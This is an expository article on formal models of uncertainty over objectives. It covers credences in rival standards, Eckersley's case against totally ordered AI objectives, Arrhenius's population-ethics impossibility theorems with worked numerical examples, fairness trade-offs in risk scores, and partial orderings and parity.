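# Formal models of uncertainty over which of several objectives is better

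## What it means to be unsure which objective is better

An agent, whether a person, a hospital board or a computer program, may know what each of its options would lead to but not which outcome would be best, because it has no settled standard for comparing them. Philosophers study this problem as moral uncertainty, and computer scientists call it utility uncertainty or uncertain objectives. Some formal models assign probabilities to rival standards, some assign a probability to each comparison between two outcomes, and some leave certain pairs of outcomes unranked.

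Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who was then director of research at the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that a medical decision system could offer three treatments instead of recommending one. One would maximise the patient's life span, one would minimise suffering and one would minimise cost. In an invented example, surgery gives a patient nine more years, many of them painful, and costs £40,000. A long course of a drug gives six years with moderate pain and costs £70,000. Palliative care gives two years with almost no pain and costs £15,000. A person who accepts all these figures can still be unsure how to weigh life span, suffering and cost against one another.

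### Objectives, rankings and credences

An objective is a standard for judging which outcomes are better than others, and sometimes by how much. "Longer life" is an objective. So is the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's National Health Service uses to value each year of life gained, weighted by the quality of that year. Eckersley cites this as a working example in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019).

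A ranking is transitive if, whenever a is better than b and b is better than c, a is also better than c. A total ordering is a transitive ranking in which, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Eckersley's formal definition is stricter because it includes antisymmetry, the rule that if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as a, then a and b are the same outcome. Read literally, that rule forbids ties between different outcomes. The looser definition suits a hospital better, since two different treatments may be equally good.

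A utility function gives every outcome a number. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) state the usual requirement that the number for a is at least as high as the number for b exactly when the agent weakly prefers a to b (likes a at least as much as b). If an agent strictly prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no utility function can represent its preferences, because the number for a would have to be higher than itself.

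If only the order of these numbers matters, then 9, 6 and 2 describe the same objective as 3, 2 and 1. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the standard philosophical treatment, calls such a scale ordinal. On an interval scale, the ratios between differences also have meaning. The drug adds four years over palliative care and surgery adds three over the drug, whereas 3, 2 and 1 would make the two gains equal.

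A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. Here the claim is usually that a certain objective is the correct one. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as numbers between zero and one, but they do not assume that anyone has precise credences, and they expect their conclusions to hold for imprecise ones too.

A credence measures confidence that an objective is correct, while a weight sets how much a consideration counts within an objective. A hospital whose scoring formula gives 40 per cent of the points to length of life and 30 per cent each to suffering and cost has one objective and no doubt about it, and the formula yields a single total ordering. If the hospital instead had a credence of 0.4 that length of life is the correct standard, it would not have settled on a formula. In practice, the competing objectives would more often be formulas than single considerations,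 since few doctors think that only length of life counts, but the arithmetic of credences is the same for both.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about value

MacAskill and colleagues separate the two kinds of doubt with a pair of cases about a doctor named Susan. In the first, adapted from Frank Jackson, her patient has one of two equally likely conditions. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost cures the patient either way. Susan is unsure about a fact, namely which condition her patient has. A better test could in principle settle this, although the case rules out further tests.

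In the second case, Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets it all, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it all, she survives with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, each survives with 49. Susan knows all this and is sure that welfare should be added up, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or for as much as a human's. She thinks each is equally likely. No blood test would help her answer that question, but more reflection might. In the example, Susan pays $5 for a letter in which her future self explains the view she has come to by then.

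The second case also shows how much depends on the kind of scale. If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, the three options are worth 50 (all to Anne), 49 (split) and 0 (all to Charlotte). If it counts fully, they are worth 50, 98 and 100. Splitting the vial is therefore certain not to be the best option, and in any pair of options each has a probability of 0.5 of being the better. The order alone gives Susan no reason to split. MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think it reckless not to split, but their argument relies on the sizes of the differences, since splitting is only slightly worse than the best option on either view while each of the others risks a grave wrong.

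Most real decisions involve both kinds of doubt. A surgeon is unsure both how long the patient will live and how much the extra years are worth if they are painful. MacAskill and colleagues mostly assume that the facts are certain to keep the problem simple, and the facts are certain in the hospital example for the same reason.

### Two readings of "70 per cent sure"

An agent that is 70 per cent sure that A is better may be comparing two objectives or two outcomes. In his paper, Eckersley uses both readings. He introduces the idea with a system that has some level of confidence about "which of two objectives is better", such as 70 per cent against 30. His formal definition, however, gives the probability that one outcome is better than another.

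The two numbers are different, but a simple sum connects them. Assume that exactly one objective on the agent's list is correct, so that the credences add up to 1. Then outcome a is better than outcome b just in case the correct objective ranks a above b, and so:

P(a is better than b) = the sum of the credences of all objectives that rank a above b.

For the three treatments, with credences picked for illustration, the agent's position might look like this.

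| Objective | Credence | Treatments, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 0.4 | surgery, drug, palliative care |
| Less suffering | 0.3 | palliative care, drug, surgery |
| Lower cost | 0.3 | palliative care, surgery, drug |

Surgery is better than the drug under two objectives, longer life and lower cost, so the probability that it is better is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The agent is 70 per cent sure of this ranking although it is not 70 per cent sure of any single objective. Palliative care is better than surgery with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and better than the drug with the same probability. Palliative care is therefore more likely than not to be better than each alternative, even though it ranks last under longer life, the most probable objective.

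Confusing the credence in an objective with the probability that the outcome it ranks higher is better does little harm when there are only two objectives, because the two numbers are equal whenever the objectives disagree about a pair of outcomes. With three or more objectives the numbers can differ, and a single pairwise probability no longer reveals the credences. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in longer life and 0.3 in less suffering would, like the agent in the table, be 70 per cent sure that surgery beats the drug. But it would also be 70 per cent sure that surgery beats palliative care, while the agent in the table is only 40 per cent sure.

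If a and b are equally good under some objective, the credence in that objective counts toward neither the probability that a is better nor the probability that b is better, so these two probabilities add up to less than 1.

A distribution over orderings gives a probability to each complete ranking of the outcomes. An uncertain ordering gives, for each pair of outcomes, the probability that the first is better, and can be computed from a distribution using the sum above. MIT Technology Review uses "uncertain ordering" more loosely, for a distribution over two complete rankings. One puts friendly soldiers over friendly civilians over enemy soldiers and applies three-quarters of the time, while the other puts friendly civilians first and applies a quarter of the time. The uncertain ordering computed from this distribution has friendly soldiers above friendly civilians with probability 0.75,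 and both above enemy soldiers with probability 1.

Psychologists have long used the same sum, but with probabilities that describe how often a chooser is in each state of preference, rather than credences about which ranking is correct. A chooser whose preferences shift from one trial to the next need not be in any doubt about value. Song and colleagues apply the sum in this way to language models, and the 2022 article *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people with injuries to part of the frontal lobe.

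### Better, equal, unknown, incomparable

An agent comparing surgery with palliative care can be in one of four states. It may hold that one of the two outcomes is better. It may hold that they are equally good, in which case any improvement to one, however small, would make that one better. It may not know which is better, in which case it divides its credence among the possible answers. Or it may hold that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so making the surgery £100 cheaper need not make it better than palliative care.

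Not knowing is a state of the agent, whereas the other three answers are claims about the outcomes themselves. The difference is hard to see from outside. A doctor who has no idea whether surgery is better will not change her mind over £100 any more than one who thinks the two incomparable. Some philosophers hold that there is nothing more to see, and that apparently incomparable things are comparable after all but hard for us to compare, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists among several. (The encyclopedia's word for the relation just defined is "incommensurable"; it keeps "incomparable" for a narrower case, in which no positive relation of value holds at all.)

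Probabilities of "better" do not capture all four states. An agent certain that two outcomes are equally good gives zero probability to either being better, and so does an agent certain that they are incomparable. A model needs something more to distinguish these two cases.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest relevant debate was among Catholic thinkers, who discussed how to act when moral authorities disagree. MacAskill and colleagues trace it through Bartolomé de Medina in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. The modern philosophical literature is young. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length.

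Computer scientists began modelling uncertainty about utilities because asking people for their utilities takes a very long time. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, an older conference paper posted online that year, studied decisions about prenatal testing. Their problem had 108 outcomes, 66 after simplification, and interviewers got through about ten an hour. They proposed putting a probability distribution over a patient's utilities and learning it from earlier patients, so that they could ask each new patient far fewer questions. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined the natural rule for acting on such a distribution, which is to average an option's expected utility over all the utility functions the person might have.

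*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this kind of uncertainty part of a proposal for safe AI. In its model, now called the assistance game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible rewards. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game this way.

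In all three of these works, the agent is unsure what somebody wants. This is doubt about a fact, even though the fact is about values, and observation can reduce it. Susan's doubt about the chimpanzee is different, because she could know what everyone concerned wants and still be unsure. The mathematics is largely the same for both kinds of doubt, since each uses a probability distribution over utility functions. Whether results about one kind apply to the other depends on what counts as evidence that an objective is correct, which the mathematics doesn't specify.

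*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applied the philosophers' version to machine learning. It replaces an ordinary learning agent's single reward function with one for each ethical theory, and the agent has to find a compromise among them based on its credences in the theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026) also uses credences in ethical theories to set an AI agent's utility function, but argues that the agent should adjust those credences to its circumstances, for example when it has too little time or computing power to apply a theory that requires working out consequences.

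Eckersley's paper connects the subject with the impossibility theorems of ethics. Eckersley's homepage lists it as a poster at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 and a paper at the SafeAI workshop in 2019. Its subtitle, "why your AGI should not have a utility function", refers to artificial general intelligence, but Eckersley applies the thesis to more modest systems too, arguing that medical decision support, autonomous weapons and any rigidly rule-bound bureaucracy that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a totally ordered objective.

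His argument starts from proofs that no total ordering of populations can satisfy a handful of plausible moral principles at once. He considers five responses and rejects four:

- One could say that present systems are too small for this to matter. Eckersley answers that a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off some people's life span, quality of life and fertility against other people's.
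- One could let the system learn its objective from human feedback. But if what it learns is mathematically a utility function, the theorems apply to it just the same.
- One could look for a better exchange rate between the competing goals. Eckersley thinks that a fixed rate between a total and an average makes no conceptual sense, and that cleverer formulas do not escape the theorems either.
- One could give up one of the principles. With so little agreement on which should go, he considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a machine.

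He favours making the objective itself uncertain, either with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or with probabilities over total orderings.

The theorems show that every total ordering breaks some principle, but they do not show that a machine should therefore not have one. That conclusion also rests on Eckersley's judgement about the fourth response, that under such disagreement it is worse to pick a principle to break than to leave the matter open. A critic could reply that the system will have to act anyway, and that its actions will favour some principles over others whether or not anyone wrote the choice down.

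His two remedies also differ in whether they assume that a correct total ordering exists. An agent with a partial ordering can hold that no total ordering is correct, while an agent with probabilities over total orderings supposes that one of them is correct but does not know which. If the second agent then averages the orderings' utilities, weighted by its credence in each, it again has a utility function and therefore a total ordering. Even if one of the total orderings is correct, it must break at least one of the principles.

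## Why no single ranking satisfies common moral principles

The principles that every total ordering must break belong to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. For example, a policy that raises birth rates may lead to a future with more people who are each worse off. Judging whether that future is better requires weighing the number of lives against their quality.

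Philosophers in this field describe each life by its lifetime welfare. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is worse than one with nothing good or bad in it. Suppose a life at 100 is excellent and lives at 1 to 4 are barely worth living.

One simple method ranks populations by total welfare. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of one trillion, so 1.1 trillion people at level 1 would be better. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) started the modern debate, named this the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Ranking by average welfare avoids this conclusion but can favor adding a person in torment over adding many people with good lives. If 1,000 people live at level 100, adding one person in torment at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while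 adding 1,000 people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75.

### Four conditions that conflict

Cleverer formulas do not help, because the principles themselves conflict. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, his doctoral dissertation at Uppsala, proved several theorems to this effect. The one that Eckersley presents as the simplest has four conditions, all of which apply when other things are equal:

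- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low welfare level, and any group of people at the high level. For some number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the equal population is better.
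- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone in a population better off, while adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make the population worse.

Four invented populations bring out the conflict.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 people at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Suppose that A is a population of the kind described in Quality, and that a million people at the low level are enough for Inequality Aversion to apply. The first three steps below follow the short proof in Thomas (2016), *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Quality then gives the final comparison, which makes the ranking circular.

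1. B is at least as good as A, by Dominance Addition. The original 1,000 people rise from 100 to 101, and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. C is at least as good as B, by Inequality Aversion. A thousand people fall from 101 to 2, but a million rise from 1 to 2.
3. D is better than C, by Egalitarian Dominance, since everyone is at 3 instead of 2.
4. A is at least as good as D, by Quality.

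The first three steps imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. No utility function u can represent all four steps, because it would have to satisfy u(A) ≤ u(B) ≤ u(C) < u(D) ≤ u(A).

The proof does not depend on the figure of a million. Inequality Aversion guarantees only that some number of people at the low level is large enough, and that number might be in the trillions. But Quality has to hold against low-welfare populations of every size, including that one.

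Eckersley's wording of Quality and Egalitarian Dominance matches the dissertation almost exactly. On Dominance Addition, however, Thomas points out that Arrhenius usually claims only that B is not worse than A, which is weaker than "at least as good" if the two could be incomparable. The four conditions still conflict under this weaker reading. A is at least as good as D, D is better than C, and C is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A is better than B, which Dominance Addition rules out. Therefore, a partial ordering cannot fully satisfy all four conditions either, although it can violate one of them less severely by leaving a comparison open instead of reversing it.

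Arrhenius writes in the dissertation that he has found some reasons to dispute this result's conditions, and he goes on to prove other theorems from conditions he finds harder to reject.

### The six conditions of the 2000 article

The other theorem that Eckersley uses comes from Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. An axiology ranks outcomes by how good they are, and a welfarist one looks only at people's welfare. The theorem combines three principles with three conclusions to avoid:

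- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.** For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
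- **No Repugnant Conclusion.**
- **No Sadistic Conclusion.** Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare, if nobody else's welfare changes.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

As a numerical example of the proof, suppose again that A (the 1,000 people at 100) is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, and that Minimal Non-Extreme Priority holds for n = 10.

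| Population | Members | Comparison with the next population |
|---|---|---|
| V | 101,000 people at 2 | At least as good as W, which is unequal and has an average of 1.99 (No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion) |
| W | A, 10 more people at 100, and 99,990 at 1 | At least as good as X (No Sadistic Conclusion) |
| X | A, 10 more people at 100, and one at −1 | At least as good as Y (Minimal Non-Extreme Priority) |
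| Y | A and 11 people at 4 | At least as good as Z (argument below) |
| Z | A and 100,000 people at 3 | Better than V, where everyone is at 2 (Dominance) |

Y is at least as good as Z whether or not adding the 11 people to A makes things worse. If it does, then by Addition, adding 100,000 people at 3 is at least as bad, so Y is at least as good as Z. If it does not, Y is at least as good as A. A is at least as good as a population of 101,000 people at 4, because otherwise the Repugnant Conclusion would follow. That population is in turn at least as good as Z, which is unequal and has an average of only 3.96. The principles therefore imply that V is better than itself.

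This proof assumes more than the simpler one. It compares averages, so welfare must be measured on an interval scale, not just ordered. It also treats "not worse" as "at least as good", which is correct only if every pair of populations is comparable. Arrhenius acknowledges that the theorem fails without that assumption.

Eckersley describes the proof as a circle of states in which one of the principles requires each state to be better than the next. In the original, however, only the Dominance step ranks one state strictly above another, and the step from Y to Z depends on several conditions together, including an "if … then" rule that ranks no pair by itself.

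Eckersley also words two of the unwelcome conclusions more strongly than Arrhenius does. In Eckersley's version of the Sadistic Conclusion, for any sufficiently large addition of people with positive welfare, adding some small number of horribly tortured people instead would be better. Arrhenius needs only one case in which adding people with negative welfare is better. Eckersley's "Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion" covers every equal population of two or more people, while the theorem concerns a single case.

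Critical-level utilitarianism, a theory by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, implies the Sadistic Conclusion as Arrhenius defines it but not as Eckersley does. The theory subtracts a fixed critical level, say 10, from each person's welfare before adding up. Lives at 1 then count as −9 each, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. But adding 100 people at 1 lowers the total by 900, while adding ten people at −20 lowers it by only 300, so the theory implies Arrhenius's version. It avoids Eckersley's version because adding people at 100 always raises the total. If his list is read word for word, the theory avoids all six conclusions on it. A footnote in his paper allows that the added lives may be only slightly above zero, which suggests that he meant something closer to Arrhenius's version. The theorem still holds, but the conclusions that no total ordering can avoid are milder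 than his list implies.

### Replies that keep a single ranking

A single ranking may still be correct, because one of the conditions may be false. The philosopher Victor Moberger argues that such results support neither moral scepticism nor the view that there are no objective moral facts. But every way of giving up a condition has a drawback.

One option is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and rank by total welfare, which satisfies every other condition in both theorems. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) offers four lines of argument for the conclusion, one of which, the "Benign Addition Proof", resembles the route from A to D above. Huemer argues that opposition to the conclusion rests on a bare intuition that several factors may have distorted, and that the theories that avoid the conclusion have even stranger consequences. He concludes that the intuition is among the best candidates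 for revision.

Ranking populations by total welfare has a worse implication than the Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks 1,000 people at 100 (a total of 100,000) below a population of 1,000 people in torment at −100 and 70,000 people at 3 (a total of 110,000). Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) noted that all earlier theorems included a condition against the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, and proposed a theorem with a weaker condition instead. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it, with a slightly weaker result. So someone who can tolerate the ordinary conclusion, but not the version with people in torment, still has a conflict to resolve.

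A second option is to reject Dominance Addition. In comments that Arrhenius quotes, Parfit thought it easy to believe that adding people whose lives are only just worth living makes an outcome worse. Someone who believes this can also believe that adding the newcomers in B makes the outcome worse by more than the small gain to the original 1,000 makes it better. But extra good lives then count against an outcome, and it is hard to avoid concluding that adding some number of them is worse than adding a few bad lives. Critical-level utilitarianism and the average view both imply this.

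Rejecting Inequality Aversion means holding that no number of gains to the worse-off can make up for certain losses to the best-off. Anyone who thinks barely good lives are strongly inferior to excellent ones holds this view. Calvin Baker defines "strongly inferior" to mean that any quantity of barely good lives is worse than any quantity of excellent ones. Thomas gives a reason to doubt the view. Welfare can fall from 101 to 2 in a finite number of tiny steps, each worth about as much as eating a gram of chocolate. If Inequality Aversion fails, then at some step one very fortunate person's loss of that gram outweighs a gain for any number of worse-off people.

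Theodore Sider devised a formula that illustrates a related problem. It gives full weight to the welfare of the best-off person and less to that of each person further down. If each weight is half the one before, two people with welfare 10 score 10 + 5 = 15, while one with 12 and one with 7 score 12 + 3.5 = 15.5. The unequal pair ranks higher although its total welfare is lower. Arrhenius notes that Sider rejects the formula for its treatment of inequality.

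Few people reject the remaining conditions. Ranking populations by their worst-off member satisfies all six conditions except Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, but it lets a single life at −1 outweigh any number of excellent lives. Dominance could fail if welfare should go to those who deserve it, since making a population of wrongdoers happier might not be an improvement. Arrhenius answers that we can restrict the comparison to populations that do not differ in such respects.

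Some philosophers would keep all the comparisons and give up transitivity, which leaves no ranking in the sense used here. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) explains that if an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, and the outcomes form a cycle in which each is worse than another, then every available act is wrong.

### An exchange rate between total and average

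One compromise is to count both total and average wellbeing, with a fixed exchange rate between them. Eckersley's objection that such a rate makes no conceptual sense is too strong, because the formula "total + w × average" is well defined, with w measured in people. But he is right that one term can completely outweigh the other.

When w is 1,000, total and average contribute equally to the value of A. A then scores 200,000, but D scores about 3 million. Raising w to 30,000 puts A just ahead, at 3.10 million against 3.09 million. But a population ten times the size of D scores about 30 million, so the ranking still implies the Repugnant Conclusion. With w still at 30,000, adding one person at −100 to A gives 3.09 million, while adding 1,000 people at 50 gives 2.4 million, so the ranking also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

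Subtler compromises limit how much value extra people can add. Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so large populations are ranked almost by average alone. In Arrhenius's example, the first person counts as 1 and each further person counts as 0.9 times the one before. If the population starts as one person at welfare 100, adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

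*Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2022) generalises the point. For a broad class of such formulas, and under a mild assumption about what happens in the limit, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one. Outside that class there is more room. Sakamoto (2023) constructs rankings that avoid both conclusions and still satisfy several standard axioms, including one that favours transfers from the better off to the worse off, although new conflicts appear when he strengthens what counts as avoidance. Any complete ranking that avoids both conclusions as Arrhenius defines them must still break one of his other four conditions. Eckersley's claim that no formula escapes the theorems is therefore correct, but the formulas do not all fail in the same place. (He also cites Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who study averages across moral theories instead of across quantities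 of welfare.)

### Learning the ranking from people

Eckersley points out that the theorems apply to utility functions a machine learns from human judgements as well as to rankings people write down, and argues that the supervisors' own pairwise choices will contain the conflict.

A hypothetical survey shows how this conflict affects a trained reward model. Suppose researchers ask equally often about each neighbouring pair in the circle from A to D. Eighty per cent of answers favour B over A, C over B and D over C, and 60 per cent favour A over D. The researchers then fit a common kind of reward model, which gives each outcome one score and uses a logistic curve to turn the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. The best-fitting scores rank D first, then C, B and A. The model predicts 55 per cent agreement with each of the first three preferences and 35 per cent with the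 last. Its ranking therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that D is better than A, even though 60 per cent of answers favoured A.

The best-fitting ranking also depends on how often the researchers ask about each pair. If they ask about A and D more than three times as often as any other pair, and the percentages stay the same, the ranking reverses. A now comes first and D last, so the model ranks 1,001,000 people at 2 above the same number at 3.

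A learned ranking thus violates at least one of the conditions rather than containing a contradiction, and the mix of questions can determine which. Eckersley's argument holds in this form, and he says that a learning system must either violate some of the intuitions or represent uncertainty. For someone who already accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, a ranking that implies it is not mistaken, and learning may be a reasonable way to find out which condition people are most willing to give up. The objection that is harder to answer is that this choice can be made without anyone involved noticing.

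A learned ranking can also avoid the contradiction if it covers too few outcomes for a circle to form. Arrhenius assumes that an axiology ranks all logically possible populations. A model that only compares treatments for one existing patient does not need to rank A against D, though a model that advises on fertility treatment or public health comes closer to needing to. A model that compares pairs directly, without scoring each outcome, could reproduce all four majority answers. It would then have no ranking, and whichever of the four populations it picked, its own comparisons would favor another.

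### Fair risk scores are a different problem

Eckersley suspects that similar theorems hold for other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. He cites two proofs that some natural standards of fairness are incompatible for risk scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool for predicting reoffending can equalise three figures across them: the share of reoffenders it flags, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the rate of false alarms among those who do not reoffend. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. Suppose also that in both groups the tool flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and that 80 per cent of the people it flags do so. In the first group it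 must flag 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second it must flag 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who will not reoffend. The rate of false alarms is therefore 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2017) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability.

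These theorems do not involve a cycle of comparisons, because each standard describes a single tool and does not rank outcomes. The standards conflict mathematically when the two groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect. No tool can then be fair by every standard, but a court could still rank imperfect tools consistently by deciding how much each kind of unfairness matters. Arrow's theorem, which Eckersley also mentions, is different again because it concerns methods of combining many people's rankings into one.

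## Rankings that leave some comparisons open

A total ordering ranks every pair of populations, so it must break one of Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley's first remedy is to let an agent rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others open.

### How a partial ordering arises

A partial ordering is a relation, "at least as good as", with two properties. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive. Unlike in a total ordering, there may be pairs in which neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Any pair a and b therefore falls into one of four cases:

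- a is at least as good as b, but not the reverse: a is better.
- b is at least as good as a, but not the reverse: b is better.
- Each is at least as good as the other: they are equally good.
- Neither is at least as good as the other: the comparison is open.

A simple way to get a partial ordering is to compare options under several objectives and keep only the comparisons that hold under all of them. Suppose the hospital considers only length of life and cost.

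| Treatment | Years of life | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 9 | £40,000 |
| Drug | 6 | £70,000 |
| Palliative care | 2 | £15,000 |

Surgery gives more years than the drug and costs less, so it is better on both objectives. Palliative care costs less than the other two treatments but gives fewer years, so its comparisons with them stay open. In general, for a set U of utility functions, option a is at least as good as option b exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in U.

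Every partial ordering has a representation of this kind, with one function for each outcome x. That function gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as x and 0 to the rest. Suppose a is at least as good as b. By transitivity, a is also at least as good as any x that b is at least as good as, so no function scores b above a. If a is not at least as good as b, the function for b scores b at 1 and a at 0. So a is at least as good as b exactly when every function scores a at least as high as b.

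Economists wanted a similar result for gambles. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped completeness, the axiom that every pair is comparable, from the theory of expected utility. He showed that a person whose preferences satisfy the remaining axioms still has a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever gamble the person prefers. But this function also ranks the pairs that the person leaves open, so we can't tell from it which pairs those are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this in 2004 with a set of functions. The person likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set.

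The number of comparisons left open depends on which functions are in the set. If the set contains only the two raw objectives, a treatment that gives one more day of life than palliative care but costs a million pounds more is incomparable with it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option does better on some dimension, but nobody finds the choice hard. Wang suggests instead using an ensemble of scoring formulas that weigh the objectives in slightly different but permissible ways. One option counts as better than another only if every formula scores it higher.

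Suppose that every permissible formula puts the value of a year of life between £2,000 and £5,000. Surgery gives seven more years than palliative care for an extra £25,000. Those years are worth £14,000 at the lowest rate and £35,000 at the highest, so the comparison stays open. The drug gives four more years than palliative care for an extra £55,000. Even at the highest rate those years are worth only £20,000, so palliative care is now better than the drug.

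### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a small-improvement test to tell incomparable options from equally good ones. Suppose that neither a nor b is better, and that a+ is a slightly improved version of a. If a+ is still not better than b, then a and b were not equally good, because any improvement to one of two equally good options would make it better than the other.

Surgery and palliative care pass this test for incomparability. A £100 discount makes surgery better than it was, but some formulas still rank it above palliative care and others below. The price would have to fall by more than £11,000 before every formula ranked surgery higher. With a single formula that valued a year at exactly £25,000 ÷ 7, or about £3,571, the two treatments would be equally good, and a £100 discount would make surgery better.

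Wang applies the test to a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, he would still have no preference.

Open comparisons also differ from ties in that they are not transitive. If a ties with b and b ties with c, then a ties with c. But in the table, surgery and the drug are both incomparable with palliative care, and surgery is still better than the drug.

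An ensemble almost never ranks two different options as equally good. Two treatments that differ in both years and cost can tie at no more than one exchange rate, so an ensemble of formulas with several rates will either rank one above the other or leave the comparison open. A hospital convinced that two quite different treatments are exactly equally good cannot express this view with such an ensemble.

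### What an open comparison could be

The test rules out equality but does not show what relation holds instead. On one account, people do not know how the options compare. Wang describes this as a minority position and rejects it, because Sartre's student could know exactly what each choice would lead to and still be torn. A defender of the account can reply that such a student knows the consequences but not how much they matter.

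John Broome thinks these are borderline cases of "better than", which is vague just as "bald" is. According to a common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it would be true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Surgery is better than palliative care" would be true under some of these ways and false under others, so it is neither true nor false. But "one of them is better or they are equally good" would be true under all of them, so it is true.

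Joseph Raz denies even that. For him, incomparability is real, with no hidden fact to discover and no vague word to sharpen.

Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* contrasts it with a "standard view" on which every ranking uses only "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Her best-known argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad painter, and a series of tiny improvements would make that painter as creative as Michelangelo. If no tiny improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither is more creative and they are not equal. Critics can reply that arguments from tiny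 steps are unreliable, since the same reasoning would prove that removing grains one by one never destroys a heap of sand.

Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), start from the set of permissible rankings. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the rankings disagree, the proportion that put it higher measures how close it comes to being better. An option that ranks higher in 95 of 100 permissible rankings is "almost better". This proportion is not a credence, because someone who is certain that all 100 rankings are permissible has no doubt left to resolve.

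If there are infinitely many permissible rankings, the proportion depends on how we measure the set. Surgery ranks above palliative care whenever a year of life is worth more than £3,571. Those values make up 48 per cent of the range from £2,000 to £5,000, but only 27 per cent if we express the same exchange rates as years per pound. Hájek and Rabinowicz extend their account to infinite sets, but they still need a way to choose the measure.

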